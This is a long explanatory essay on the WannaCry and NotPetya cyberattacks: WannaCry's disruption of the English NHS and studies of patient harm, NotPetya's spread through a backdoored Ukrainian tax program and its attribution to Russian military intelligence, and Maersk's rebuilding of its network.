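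If the attribution is correct, WannaCry's makers had a state's backing, so the attack does not illustrate Kryptos Logic's May 2017 conclusion that one person with leaked tools could now do as much damage as a state. Even with that backing, they produced a worm that could barely collect a ransom.

### WannaCry after 2017

WannaCry kept spreading after the outbreak ended. By December 2017 Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million contacts with the registered address, which was receiving at least 100 million more each month. One computer can make many contacts, so this is not a count of infected machines. A single infection could still spread widely. One organisation that escaped the first wave had one infected machine on May 18 and had made nearly 150,000 contacts by May 25. Kryptos Logic guessed that at least 15,000 of the organisation's computers were involved.

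When the kill switch stopped the worm on a machine, the machine showed no sign of trouble, so its owner had no prompt to install the patch. Companies also set up new computers from old copies of Windows, and WannaCry could infect them before they received the updates.

In August 2018, almost 17 months after the patch was released, the worm reached TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* says that a mass infection forced TSMC to suspend production. The company blamed a mistake made while installing software on a new machine, which then spread the malware when it joined the company's network. *WannaCry Aftershock*, by the security vendor Xcitium, says that about 10,000 machines were affected and that they rebooted without displaying a ransom note. If the exploit itself was crashing them, as it had crashed the XP machines in Kryptos Logic's tests, the kill switch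 could not have helped, because the machines would have crashed before the malware checked it.

Antivirus programs still block WannaCry regularly. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that 7.14 percent of the 71,860 customers who faced ransomware between April and June 2026, or about 5,100 people, encountered WannaCry. Only a catch-all category ranked higher, so WannaCry was the most common named ransomware family. Its share was 7.80 percent a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2023, it was 14.45 percent of 46,872 customers, or about 6,800 people, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2023. Non-mobile statistics*. Since then, the share has fallen by about half, but the number of people has fallen by only about a quarter.

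These figures count attacks that Kaspersky's software stopped, so they are a poor guide to how many machines WannaCry still encrypts. They also overstate WannaCry's current importance relative to ransomware that people operate by hand, which reaches fewer victims but can do far more harm to each.

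## WannaCry in the English health service

WannaCry hit the National Health Service (NHS) without being aimed at it. Its effects there are unusually well documented because English hospitals keep central records of admissions and appointments. These records give a fairly good measure of how much care patients lost, but they are much less useful for finding out whether anyone died as a result.

### The week of May 12

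The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2018) that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances or other health services. It infected 34 trusts and locked staff out of their devices. Of these 34, 25 were acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The other 46 disrupted trusts reported no infection, but some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some could not reach records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices, about 8 percent of the total.

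At infected trusts, staff could not open patient records or send test results to family doctors. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS's stock, and staff disconnected an unknown number of other machines to protect them. At some hospitals, staff could not send MRI scans to the doctors treating the patient elsewhere in the building.

Five acute trusts diverted emergency patients elsewhere, including the one that runs the Royal London Hospital, a major trauma centre. Two other trusts needed outside help to keep treating emergency patients. By Tuesday, May 16, only two hospitals were still diverting patients.

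The national response was slow. NHS England, which leads the response to major incidents, first heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m. local time, declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and took charge of the response at 6:45 p.m. Hutchins had probably already registered the kill-switch address by 4 p.m. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, so trusts reported the problem to various bodies, including the police. With email down, staff shared information over WhatsApp. The National Audit Office partly blames the lack of early advice for the disruption at uninfected trusts, which had to decide for themselves what to switch off.

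NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments between May 12 and May 18. That count left out repeat outpatient visits, so NHS England used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. Nobody counted the cancelled appointments at general practices or the patients and ambulances that the five trusts turned away. NHS England said it had no plans to establish the true number of cancellations.

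### Warnings and missing patches

The government had written to trusts in 2014 saying they needed robust plans to stop using Windows XP by April 2015. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyberattacks could cut off access to patient records. The Department published its formal response a year later, two months after WannaCry. One trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, had already cancelled 2,800 appointments because of a ransomware attack in October 2016, about a seventh of the number estimated to have been cancelled across the country because of WannaCry.

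NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts on March 17 and April 28, 2017, asking trusts to install Microsoft's patch. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them failed. But it could not compel a trust to fix anything, and the Department had no formal way to check who had acted on the alerts.

As elsewhere, most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 and lacked the March patch. About 5 percent of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, including some scanners that only the manufacturer could update. Trusts could have isolated those machines from the network, though staff might then have had to transfer results by hand. According to NHS Digital, properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations from the worm.

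The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between whether a trust was infected and how inspectors rated its leadership. Infected trusts tended to be large, and 23 of the 34 had more staff than the median trust. A worm can reach more machines on a large Windows network, and some trusts found it hard to integrate computer systems after a merger. Luck probably mattered too. Twenty-nine of the infected trusts were in two NHS regions, the North and the Midlands and East, and NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the kill switch stopped it.

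### How much care did patients lose?

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, measured the losses from Hospital Episode Statistics, the national record of hospital activity. They took daily figures for each trust from April 1 to June 30, 2017, and treated the seven days from May 12 as the WannaCry week. The two weeks on either side got separate estimates, and the rest of the period served as the baseline. For each kind of activity, they calculated

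effect = (change from baseline at infected trusts) − (change from baseline at other trusts)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything common to all hospitals that week. The model also adjusted for the day of the week, bank holidays and lasting differences between trusts.

| Activity | Change per infected trust per day | Percentage change | Total for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
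| Emergency admissions | −4.8 | −4% | −1,066 |
| Planned admissions | −10.9 | −9% | −2,176 |
| All admissions | −12.8 | −6% | −2,936 |
| Visits to accident and emergency (A&E) | −19.4 | −6% | −3,760 |
| Outpatient appointments cancelled by the hospital | +59.7 | +50% | +13,534 |

Each row is a separate estimate, so the first two do not add up to the third. Nearly all the lost planned admissions were day cases, in which the patient goes home the same day. The figure for cancelled outpatient appointments is lower than NHS England's 19,494, but it covers only infected trusts, so the two are reasonably consistent.

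Ghafur and colleagues found no significant change in total activity across all trusts, but a loss of 2,900 admissions could easily have gone undetected. English hospitals admitted about 298,000 patients that week, and the national estimate has a margin of error of nearly 5,000 in either direction. Some patients also went to other hospitals, perhaps because they had learned from news reports which ones to avoid. This reduced admissions at the infected trusts without changing the total for the NHS.

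Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost activity at £5.9 million (95 percent confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million), using the standard prices the NHS pays for each type of care. Inpatient admissions made up £4 million of this.

### £5.9 million or £92 million?

The most commonly quoted estimate of WannaCry's cost to the NHS is £92 million, from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). The Department attributed £19 million to lost care, £0.5 million to extra IT support during the attack, and £72 million to IT work in the following weeks to restore data and systems.

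The two estimates differ by about £86 million. More than £72 million of that is IT work, which Ghafur and colleagues did not count. The other £13 million or so comes from different estimates of lost care. The Department assumed that WannaCry disrupted 1 percent of all NHS care for a week, including general practice. Ghafur and colleagues used hospital records and counted only the infected trusts.

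The Department's assumption of 1 percent was reasonable for hospitals. Infected trusts lost 2,936 admissions, almost exactly 1 percent of the national total for the week. It is unknown whether general practice lost as much. WannaCry struck on a Friday, and most practices close at weekends, so technicians had two days to install patches before patients returned.

The £72 million is much harder to check. Nobody had systematically collected the costs of recovery, and the Department decided that asking every organisation for them would be too expensive. It assumed an average amount of IT work for each organisation, based on its size and how badly the attack had disrupted it. The Department had a few reports from individual trusts but said they were not enough for a robust estimate. In one of them, Barts Health, which runs the Royal London, put its losses at about £4.8 million, including lost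 income and the cost of outside experts. That figure makes a large national IT bill plausible, but Barts was among the worst-affected trusts, so its losses are a poor guide to the average.

Nearly four-fifths of the best-known estimate of WannaCry's cost to the NHS is for repairing computers, and that part has the least evidence behind it. The £5.9 million estimate for lost care is a better starting point for measuring harm to patients, though it leaves out general practice and the 46 trusts that had disruption without reporting an infection. It also counts only what the lost care would have cost to provide, and the harm to a patient whose cancer diagnosis is delayed may be far greater.

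### Do attacks on hospitals kill people?

NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients from WannaCry. Ghafur and colleagues also found no rise in deaths in A&E. England had 310 such deaths in the WannaCry week, compared with 360 the week before, and infected trusts did no worse than the others.

They call mortality "a crude measure of patient harm" because most harm does not cause death, at least within a week. A count of deaths misses complications, medication errors and the effects of late treatment. Hospitals under strain also tend to move senior staff to emergency and critical care, which may protect the patients most likely to die while others wait. Staff reports cannot reliably fill the gap, because staff file them by computer and the attack may have stopped them from recording the harm it caused.

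The result is weak evidence even about deaths. The average trust had about 0.3 deaths in A&E per day, and the confidence interval for the effect of infection runs from 0.1 fewer deaths per day to 0.1 more. The upper end would mean about 20 extra deaths in the infected trusts' A&E departments over the week. The result isn't evidence that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out. The study also did not cover deaths on the wards, where patients stay much longer and depend on test results and drug records.

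Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, later used a broader measure and got a different result. They used an annual index of deaths in hospital or within 30 days of leaving it, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Trusts that WannaCry had affected scored significantly worse in 2017. But the study was about sharing patient data, with WannaCry as one of many background factors, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the attack caused the difference. The attack probably caused little of it, because a week of disruption would have to be extraordinarily deadly to shift a whole year's figures, and trusts with neglected computers may have had other problems that year.

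The best evidence that ransomware kills patients comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The working version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. It compares patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients discharged in the preceding five weeks, and makes the same comparison at hospitals that were not attacked. Because patients already in hospital could not have chosen to avoid the attack, a change in who was admitted cannot explain the result.

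In-hospital deaths among these patients rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working version had a wider range, 21 to 36 percent depending on the comparison group, and the lower figure was only marginally significant. The increase was larger, at 36 to 55 percent, in attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the disruption was responsible. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites an estimate from the same research of 69 to 76 deaths of Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month.

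However, McGlave and colleagues found no corresponding increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened some deaths by only a few weeks, or the effect may be too small to detect among all the deaths in that longer period. The evidence that ransomware increases deaths inside hospitals is fairly strong, but how many years of life are lost is very uncertain.

These findings make it more likely that WannaCry contributed to some deaths, since Ghafur and colleagues did not examine the group of patients at greatest risk in the American study. The effect was probably smaller than in the American hospitals, though, because admissions fell by 6 percent at infected English trusts, while patient numbers at the American hospitals fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week.

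Investigators have linked a few individual deaths to cyberattacks. On June 3, 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and general practices, mostly in south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) says that the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and that the company did not fully restore its services until December. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) reports that King's College Hospital's trust confirmed a year later that the attack had contributed to a patient's death. The trust's statement, carried by Manx Radio, listed "a long wait for a blood test result" as one of several contributing factors. A detailed review of the patient's care established the link, which a weekly count of deaths would not have revealed.

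Earlier cases are less certain. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit over a baby who was born at an Alabama hospital during a ransomware attack in 2019 and died nine months later. The suit alleged that the loss of fetal heart monitoring hid a problem that a caesarean section could have solved. Straw and colleagues report that the case was settled, so it established less than a verdict would have.

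The Synnovis attack and the typical attacks in the American data were targeted intrusions, whereas WannaCry was a worm that encrypted whatever it reached. McGlave and colleagues say that attackers usually get in through deceptive emails or known security flaws, and that some gangs deliberately targeted hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. An intruder who wants a ransom has a reason to disable the systems a hospital needs most. But the harm to patients comes from losing those systems, and a worm can encrypt a laboratory's computers too.

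Worms also pose a danger that single intrusions mostly do not, because they can hit many hospitals at once. In the American study, nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospital could not treat, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals. But the American Hospital Association (2023) describes a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021 that brought more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases to two neighbouring emergency departments. Straw and colleagues also cite a study in which the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent at hospitals near an attacked one. The exact size of that drop means little, because a few hospitals see few cardiac arrests in a short period, but the drop is still worrying.

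During WannaCry, the five trusts that turned emergency patients away could send them to hospitals with working computers. Ghafur and colleagues calculate that if the worm had infected every trust, A&E departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients that week and the lost care would have been worth £35 million. They assume that each additional trust would have lost as much as those actually infected, so their estimate cannot account for patients who would have had no working hospital nearby.

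## NotPetya: an attack on Ukraine that spread abroad

NotPetya appeared in Ukraine around midday on June 27, 2017. It reached its first victims through tax software that most Ukrainian businesses used, then spread through company networks to 64 other countries. It resembled Petya, a ransomware program from 2016, and like WannaCry it demanded $300 in Bitcoin. By the next day, some analysts had concluded that its makers never intended to restore the data.

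### The tax program

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting package that connects to the country's tax systems. Cisco Talos estimated that 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used it, while a BBC report carried by UNIAN put the share at about 90 percent, or more than 400,000 customers. Its makers put the number of machines running it at a million, according to Fox Business' *Ukraine official*. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used it.

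The Slovak security company ESET (2017) examined that year's M.E.Doc updates and found a backdoor in at least three, dated April 14, May 15 and June 22. The attackers had hidden it so well that ESET assumed they had M.E.Doc's source code. The backdoor sent its messages to M.E.Doc's update server, and they looked like routine checks for a new version. It reported which organisations' accounts were on each machine, copied email passwords, and could run any program the attackers sent back.

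On May 18 the attackers used this route to send out different ransomware, but it infected few machines. ESET guesses that M.E.Doc had accidentally spoiled the attempt with a clean update, which it had released the day before and most customers had already installed.

The attackers had more success on June 27. Cisco Talos found in the server's logs that someone had signed in with an administrator's stolen password and redirected update requests to a machine the attackers controlled. The redirection lasted from 09:12 to 12:31 UTC, and Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside those hours. The attackers then restored the server's settings, and that evening someone wiped the machine that had received the requests.

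M.E.Doc's makers at first denied that anyone had broken into their servers. Their chief executive admitted on July 5 that there was a backdoor (Fortune, 2017). Kaspersky also found NotPetya on a local news site in the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, but Talos concluded that every installation came through M.E.Doc. Even if Kaspersky was right, the news site was probably a minor source of infections.

Every step that Talos reconstructed took place over a network. The attackers needed to know which tax software Ukrainian firms used, but anyone who did business in Ukraine knew that.

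### Why patching was not enough

Once NotPetya was on one computer, it could spread to others on the same network in two ways. One used the leaked exploits EternalBlue and EternalRomance, both of which Microsoft's March patch blocked.

NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords. It collected the login details of people signed in to the infected computer, then used them to sign in to other computers and start copies of itself there. It did this with Windows tools that administrators use to manage machines remotely. If one of those people was an administrator with access to the whole company, the worm gained that access too. A patch could not stop this method, because the worm was signing in with a valid account.

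NotPetya also found targets more efficiently than Code Red, which had tried addresses at random. It could read a list of the computers on a company's network from certain servers once it had infected them.

Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) says that in the cases it investigated, NotPetya spread mostly through stolen logins. Microsoft thought this was probably because so many organisations had rushed to install the patch after WannaCry. One organisation had patched 97 percent of its computers, and NotPetya still infected the whole company. The malware could spread from a single unpatched machine if an administrator was signed in to it.

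NotPetya used an elite exploit, but a backdoor in popular software and a tool for stealing passwords seem to have contributed more to its spread. This somewhat weakens the argument that a destructive worm mainly needs an elite exploit. But getting a backdoor into software that most of a country's businesses use is also very hard.

The worm had little time to spread from each computer, because by default it restarted the machine after an hour and did not start spreading again. In a follow-up post two days after the attack, Microsoft said this had reduced the worm's reach.

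### How analysts knew that recovery was not intended

Before the restart, NotPetya encrypted documents and other common file types. Afterwards it encrypted the master file table, the index Windows uses to find files on a disk, while displaying a fake message about checking the disk for errors. It then showed the ransom note.

The note included an "installation key" for the victim to send with the payment. In the original Petya, this code contained the information the attackers needed to work out the decryption key. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reports that in NotPetya the code was random characters, so it was useless even to the attackers. Microsoft also found that the program had no means of sending them the decryption key, which rules out one reader's suggestion that they might have kept a table matching each random code to its key.

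Suiche's *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* compares the two programs' code. The 2016 version saved the parts of the disk it changed so that it could restore them. The 2017 version overwrote 18 sectors (small blocks) at the start of the disk without saving them. Suiche conceded that on most machines these sectors held nothing important, so Kaspersky's finding is the stronger evidence.

For individual files, however, Microsoft (2017) found that NotPetya saved the encryption key in a text file on each drive, in a form that only the attackers could unlock. In principle, they could have decrypted the files. But the program usually went on to encrypt the index of the disk that held them. Microsoft said that a machine in that state could not be recovered, though disk recovery tools might save some personal files. Some newer computers blocked the altered start-up code and so escaped this second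 stage.

NotPetya's makers started with a program that allowed recovery and removed that ability, which suggests that they didn't want ransom money. Failure to restore data would be weaker evidence by itself, because the ransomware may simply be badly made. WannaCry could barely match payments to victims, and few people conclude from this that its makers didn't want the money. NotPetya's makers also spent months getting the malware to its victims, yet they relied on a single email address for collecting payment, and it soon stopped working. Only 28 people paid, for a total of about $9,000, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cyber attack fails to inflict major damage on Ukraine's security facilities*.

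An unnamed Ukrainian police official said the destruction was probably cover for installing new malware, according to Fortune's *Police Suggest Petya Ransomware Attack Was a Distraction* (2017). ISSP, a security firm in Kyiv, noted that some computers on infected networks had stayed online, and wondered what the attackers had left on them. The worm's one-hour limit may be enough to explain why those computers stayed online. Wrecking a company's computers is also an odd way to hide malware there, since it brings in investigators. However, Talos thought, with moderate confidence, that the attackers would not have given up their access through M.E.Doc unless they had, or could easily get, similar access to the targets they cared about most.

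Victims had to rebuild their systems, and Microsoft reports that many had lost their backup software too. Some technicians worked from printed instructions because the servers that held the recovery plans were down. Companies kept in touch with their staff through WhatsApp and personal email.

### Out of Ukraine through company networks

Unlike WannaCry, which scanned the whole internet for victims, NotPetya scanned only the networks it had already entered. NotPetya reached other countries because some of those networks crossed borders.

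A multinational company usually connects its offices so that staff can share systems, and an administrator at headquarters may be able to sign in to computers in every country. If the Kyiv office had installed M.E.Doc, the worm could start there and use an administrator's account to reach the rest of the company without passing through the public internet. The whole company was therefore one compartment in the earlier model. Arne Schönbohm, the head of Germany's federal cyber security agency, told Reuters that NotPetya had reached every German company known to be affected through a Ukrainian subsidiary.

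Talos noticed early that NotPetya was also infecting organisations with no obvious connection to Ukraine. Some may have had less visible links, for example through a vendor. Microsoft's first warning also concerned a vendor's device in Ukraine, its security chief, Bret Arsenault, recalls in ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. His team had seconds to decide, and disconnected the whole country from Microsoft's network.

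### How many computers?

Nobody knows how many computers NotPetya infected. The published figures come from Microsoft, Symantec (as reported by eWEEK), Ukraine's cyber police, and Dmytro Shymkiv, a senior aide to Ukraine's president who had earlier run Microsoft's business in the country.

| Source | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 27 | Over 12,500 | Machines in Ukraine that encountered NotPetya |
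| Symantec, June 28 | Under 150 | Affected organisations in Ukraine |
| Cyber police, June 29 | 1,500 | Requests for help from people and companies |
| Microsoft, June 29 | Under 20,000 | Machines worldwide, over 70 percent of them in Ukraine |
| Cyber police, early July | Over 2,000 | Affected companies in Ukraine |
| Shymkiv, July 6 | 10 percent | Government and company PCs in Ukraine, half of them ruined |

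Microsoft's total is certainly too low. Maersk alone had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). Microsoft could count only machines that sent it data, and a wiped computer may never do so.

Shymkiv called his 10 percent figure a "guesstimate". If M.E.Doc alone was on a million machines, 10 percent of the country's business and government computers would be at least 100,000, more than seven times the number Microsoft saw in Ukraine. A security expert who was helping victims thought the estimate was realistic but personally knew of only 2,500 to 3,000 infected devices.

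The most widely repeated statistic, that 75 to 80 percent of infections were in Ukraine, comes from ESET and covers only computers that ran ESET's software. On June 28, Fortune (2017) reported ESET's first figures, with Ukraine at 80 percent and Italy second at around 10 percent. A day later, Ukraine was at 75 percent, and the breakdown that UNIAN published had Germany second with 9 percent, Poland third with 6 percent, and Italy outside the top seven. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the ranking changed so much in a day.

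Microsoft's separate figure of over 70 percent supports the view that most infections were in Ukraine. But both companies could easily have missed a few very large foreign victims. Suppose Maersk lost 20,000 machines outside Ukraine and nobody else abroad lost any. Ukraine would then need to have had 60,000 infections for its share to be 75 percent. That is possible if Shymkiv was right about the number of infections, but not if Microsoft was.

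Later writers also changed what the figure measures. Minárik, in *NotPetya (2017)*, writes that 80 percent of affected systems were in Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) says NotPetya did 80 percent of its damage there. If damage means financial losses, the Axios claim is almost certainly wrong, because even the highest common estimate of Ukraine's losses is about a twentieth of the usual worldwide total.

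### Effects in Ukraine

On the day of the attack, Euromaidan Press (2017) compiled a list of victims that included the Cabinet of Ministers, the state bank Oshchadbank, three regional energy companies, the post office, a large private delivery firm, several broadcasters and Boryspil, Kyiv's main airport. A later Euromaidan Press article adds that the government's website went offline and three stock exchanges suspended trading. Hromadske reported that cash machines stopped working and Kyiv metro passengers could not pay by card.

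A central bank official said the attack had affected a third of the country's banks. The infrastructure ministry lost hundreds of workstations and two of its six servers, and its minister put the cost in the "millions" (Ukrinform's *Omelian* does not specify the currency).

NotPetya took the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl offline. The attack did not affect the containment of radiation, and the plant's last reactor had shut down in 2000.

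An official at Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council told Interfax-Ukraine that the attackers had "failed to cause significant harm" and that government agencies had fared better than private companies. Officials had a reason to play down the damage, but the power stayed on, whereas earlier cyberattacks on the country's grid had caused blackouts.

The usual estimate of Ukraine's losses is 0.5 percent of GDP, or about $560 million. Johansmeyer tried to trace this figure to its source in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*. Academic work cites the news outlet Hromadske, which cites an Associated Press article that no longer seems to be available. In that article, finance minister Oleksandr Danyliuk reportedly gave 0.5 percent as the "boldest assumption", and nobody seems to know how he arrived at it.

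Johansmeyer thinks the true figure may be as low as $200 million. He takes 0.2 percent of GDP, a threshold that insurance researchers use for a significant loss, and assumes that NotPetya must have exceeded it, so his figure isn't really an estimate either.

Serhiy Demediuk, the head of Ukraine's cyber police, told the BBC that some of the country's largest companies were still too scared to tell his investigators how badly the attack had hurt them. If so, totals based on company reports would be too low, while Danyliuk's figure was meant as an upper limit. A total of a few hundred million dollars is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

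### Attribution to Russian military intelligence

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, according to Fortune's *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack* (2017). ESET (2018) links the attack to a group it calls TeleBots, saying that the outbreak started at companies where the group already had a backdoor. It also connects TeleBots to the hackers behind the earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid, but does not say which government, if any, the group works for.

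On February 15, 2018, Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the United States followed within hours. In a short statement that gave no evidence, the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. American officials cited the attack when they announced sanctions on Russian targets later in 2018, according to a transcript at the American Presidency Project. Minárik's claim that the victims took no further publicly known measures against Russia overlooks these sanctions.

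In October 2020 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. The indictment also covered attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the 2018 Winter Olympics. It is much more specific than the 2018 statements because it names individuals and their unit. However, none of the six has stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

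Russia has always denied responsibility. In 2018 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the accusations "unsubstantiated and groundless" and part of a "Russophobic campaign". Russia also pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers. The oil company Rosneft was one of the first victims to come forward, and sources told Reuters that the gas company Gazprom was also hit. Some security researchers took these infections as a sign that Moscow was not behind the attack, but they are weak evidence, because a worm spreading from Ukraine through company networks could reach Russian firms as easily as Danish ones.

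### Did the attackers mean to hit foreign companies?

Talos concluded that the targets were Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business there. On this view, the foreign damage was deliberate, perhaps to warn investors. The choice of M.E.Doc fits this view, because a foreign company that paid taxes in Ukraine was likely to have it. The attackers also knew whom they were about to hit, because their backdoor had been sending them each organisation's legal identity number since at least the spring. ESET notes that they could use these numbers to pick out particular victims. They apparently didn't use them to spare foreign subsidiaries.

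ESET thinks that the large corporations abroad were "most probably" unintended collateral damage, and Johansmeyer also calls the foreign victims unintended. Minárik suggests that the attackers kept NotPetya off the open internet to make it more targeted. This supports the view that the foreign damage was unintended, because the attackers had EternalBlue and had just seen WannaCry use it to search the whole internet. They could have done the same if they had wanted the greatest possible damage worldwide. The one-hour limit is weaker evidence, since the program had to restart a computer to encrypt its disk index.

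A third possibility is that the attackers were aiming at Ukraine and didn't much care what happened elsewhere. The White House seems to have taken this view when it called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Andy Greenberg wrote in Wired, in an article ISSP republished, that the attackers had honed the code to spread "automatically, rapidly, and indiscriminately". He quoted Craig Williams of Talos on its speed: "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone." Microsoft said in 2018 that it was unclear whether the attackers had wanted such a wide impact.

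Indifference explains the evidence best. It accounts for both the lack of internet scanning and the failure to spare foreign subsidiaries, and it explains the infections at Rosneft and Gazprom better than a plan to hit everyone with Ukrainian business does. The identity numbers show only that the attackers could have known a company had a Ukrainian office. They may not have known how far its network extended, or that one password could open all of it, but they had remote access to these networks for weeks and could have checked.

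## Maersk, Merck and other firms hit by NotPetya

Maersk had installed Microsoft's March patch and still lost most of its Windows computers to NotPetya. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, Adam Banks, who ran the shipping group's technology, says the company was very unlucky. The day before the attack, an administrator with control over the whole network had signed in to inventory the server that ran M.E.Doc, the tax program that carried the worm. The administrator's login was the first that NotPetya stole there, and it gave the worm access to almost everything else on the network.

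Banks said the worm infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, by which time it had almost run out of machines to infect. He guessed that NotPetya would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had granted administrator rights only for short periods, as one of his previous employers did.

### The loss of the directory

The hardest thing to replace was Active Directory, the Windows service that records who may use a network and what each person may open. Maersk kept copies of it on about 150 servers, called domain controllers. These servers constantly synchronised with one another, so any one could stand in for the rest (Bekker, 2018, quoting Wired's account of the attack), but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Without the directory, even a repaired PC had no working network to rejoin, because nothing could check its user's password.

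NotPetya also damaged the service that gives each device its network address. The catalogue of Maersk's backups was on an infected server. The backups themselves survived because mainframes, Linux machines and the main storage network were unaffected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, which reports a later talk by Banks. He had ordered staff to shut down the entire network, but this took six to eight hours, too long to stop a worm that spread in seven minutes. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

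### Why the ports stopped

Maersk's ships kept sailing during the attack, and the company told investors in August 2017 that it had kept full control of them (Maersk, 2017). The attack mainly affected three of its businesses: Maersk Line, which carries containers; APM Terminals, which runs ports; and Damco, which arranges freight for other companies. Some of the disruption came from Maersk shutting down systems as a precaution.

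Maersk Line was briefly unable to accept electronic bookings. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* describes shutdowns or severe slowdowns at ports including Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Nhava Sheva in India. Some terminals had to find extra storage for export containers because staff could not look up the bookings. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), summarising Wired, adds that port gates were stuck shut.

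The usual count of Maersk terminals hit by NotPetya is 17. Fortune (2017) took it from the Dutch broadcaster RTV Rijnmond, which reported on the day of the attack that the malware had struck two terminals in Rotterdam and 15 elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* gives 76 ports instead. That may be the number of ports in the group rather than the number disrupted, but the first-day count could also have missed some.

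A crane driver needs to know which container to lift and where to put it, and gate staff need to know which lorry may collect it and whether customs has released it. Maersk kept this information on systems that depended on its Windows network. When NotPetya brought down the network, the cranes and engines still worked, but people no longer had the information they needed to use them.

Much of Maersk's problem was missing records, as the customs arrangements show. Banks said that port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards. This got cargo moving before Maersk had restored all the systems that produced the records. Banks credited the arrangement with getting 95 percent of containers to their destinations on time.

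Ti Insight reports that Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in Davos the following January that volume had fallen by only 20 percent and that people had handled the other 80 percent manually. This is compatible with Banks's figure of 95 percent, which measures on-time arrival of containers and excludes cargo that Maersk never took on.

### Rebuilding from one surviving server

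Maersk needed one intact copy of the directory to restore it, and it had one only because of a power cut in West Africa. Wired says the surviving domain controller was in Ghana. Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria, where a 48-hour power cut had taken it offline. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, also named Lagos. The two executives were in a better position to know, but they disagree about how the data was transported. Powell said the server travelled first class on the next flight, while Banks said its hard drive travelled on the company jet.

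Banks thought this copy saved up to four weeks. He also recalled that Microsoft had found a way to decrypt individual PCs, although it had said publicly that machines with an encrypted disk index could not be recovered. Decrypting tens of thousands of them one at a time would have been too slow, so Maersk reinstalled everything.

Snabe said Maersk installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, which he thought would normally take six months. Other accounts give longer periods. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, which helped with the recovery as a contractor, says that rebuilding all the company's technology took five weeks. Banks said the business took three months to get fully back online. Maersk told investors on August 16, 50 days after the attack, that all "recoverable" applications were running. Most of the reinstallation therefore probably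 took ten days, with many systems returning later.

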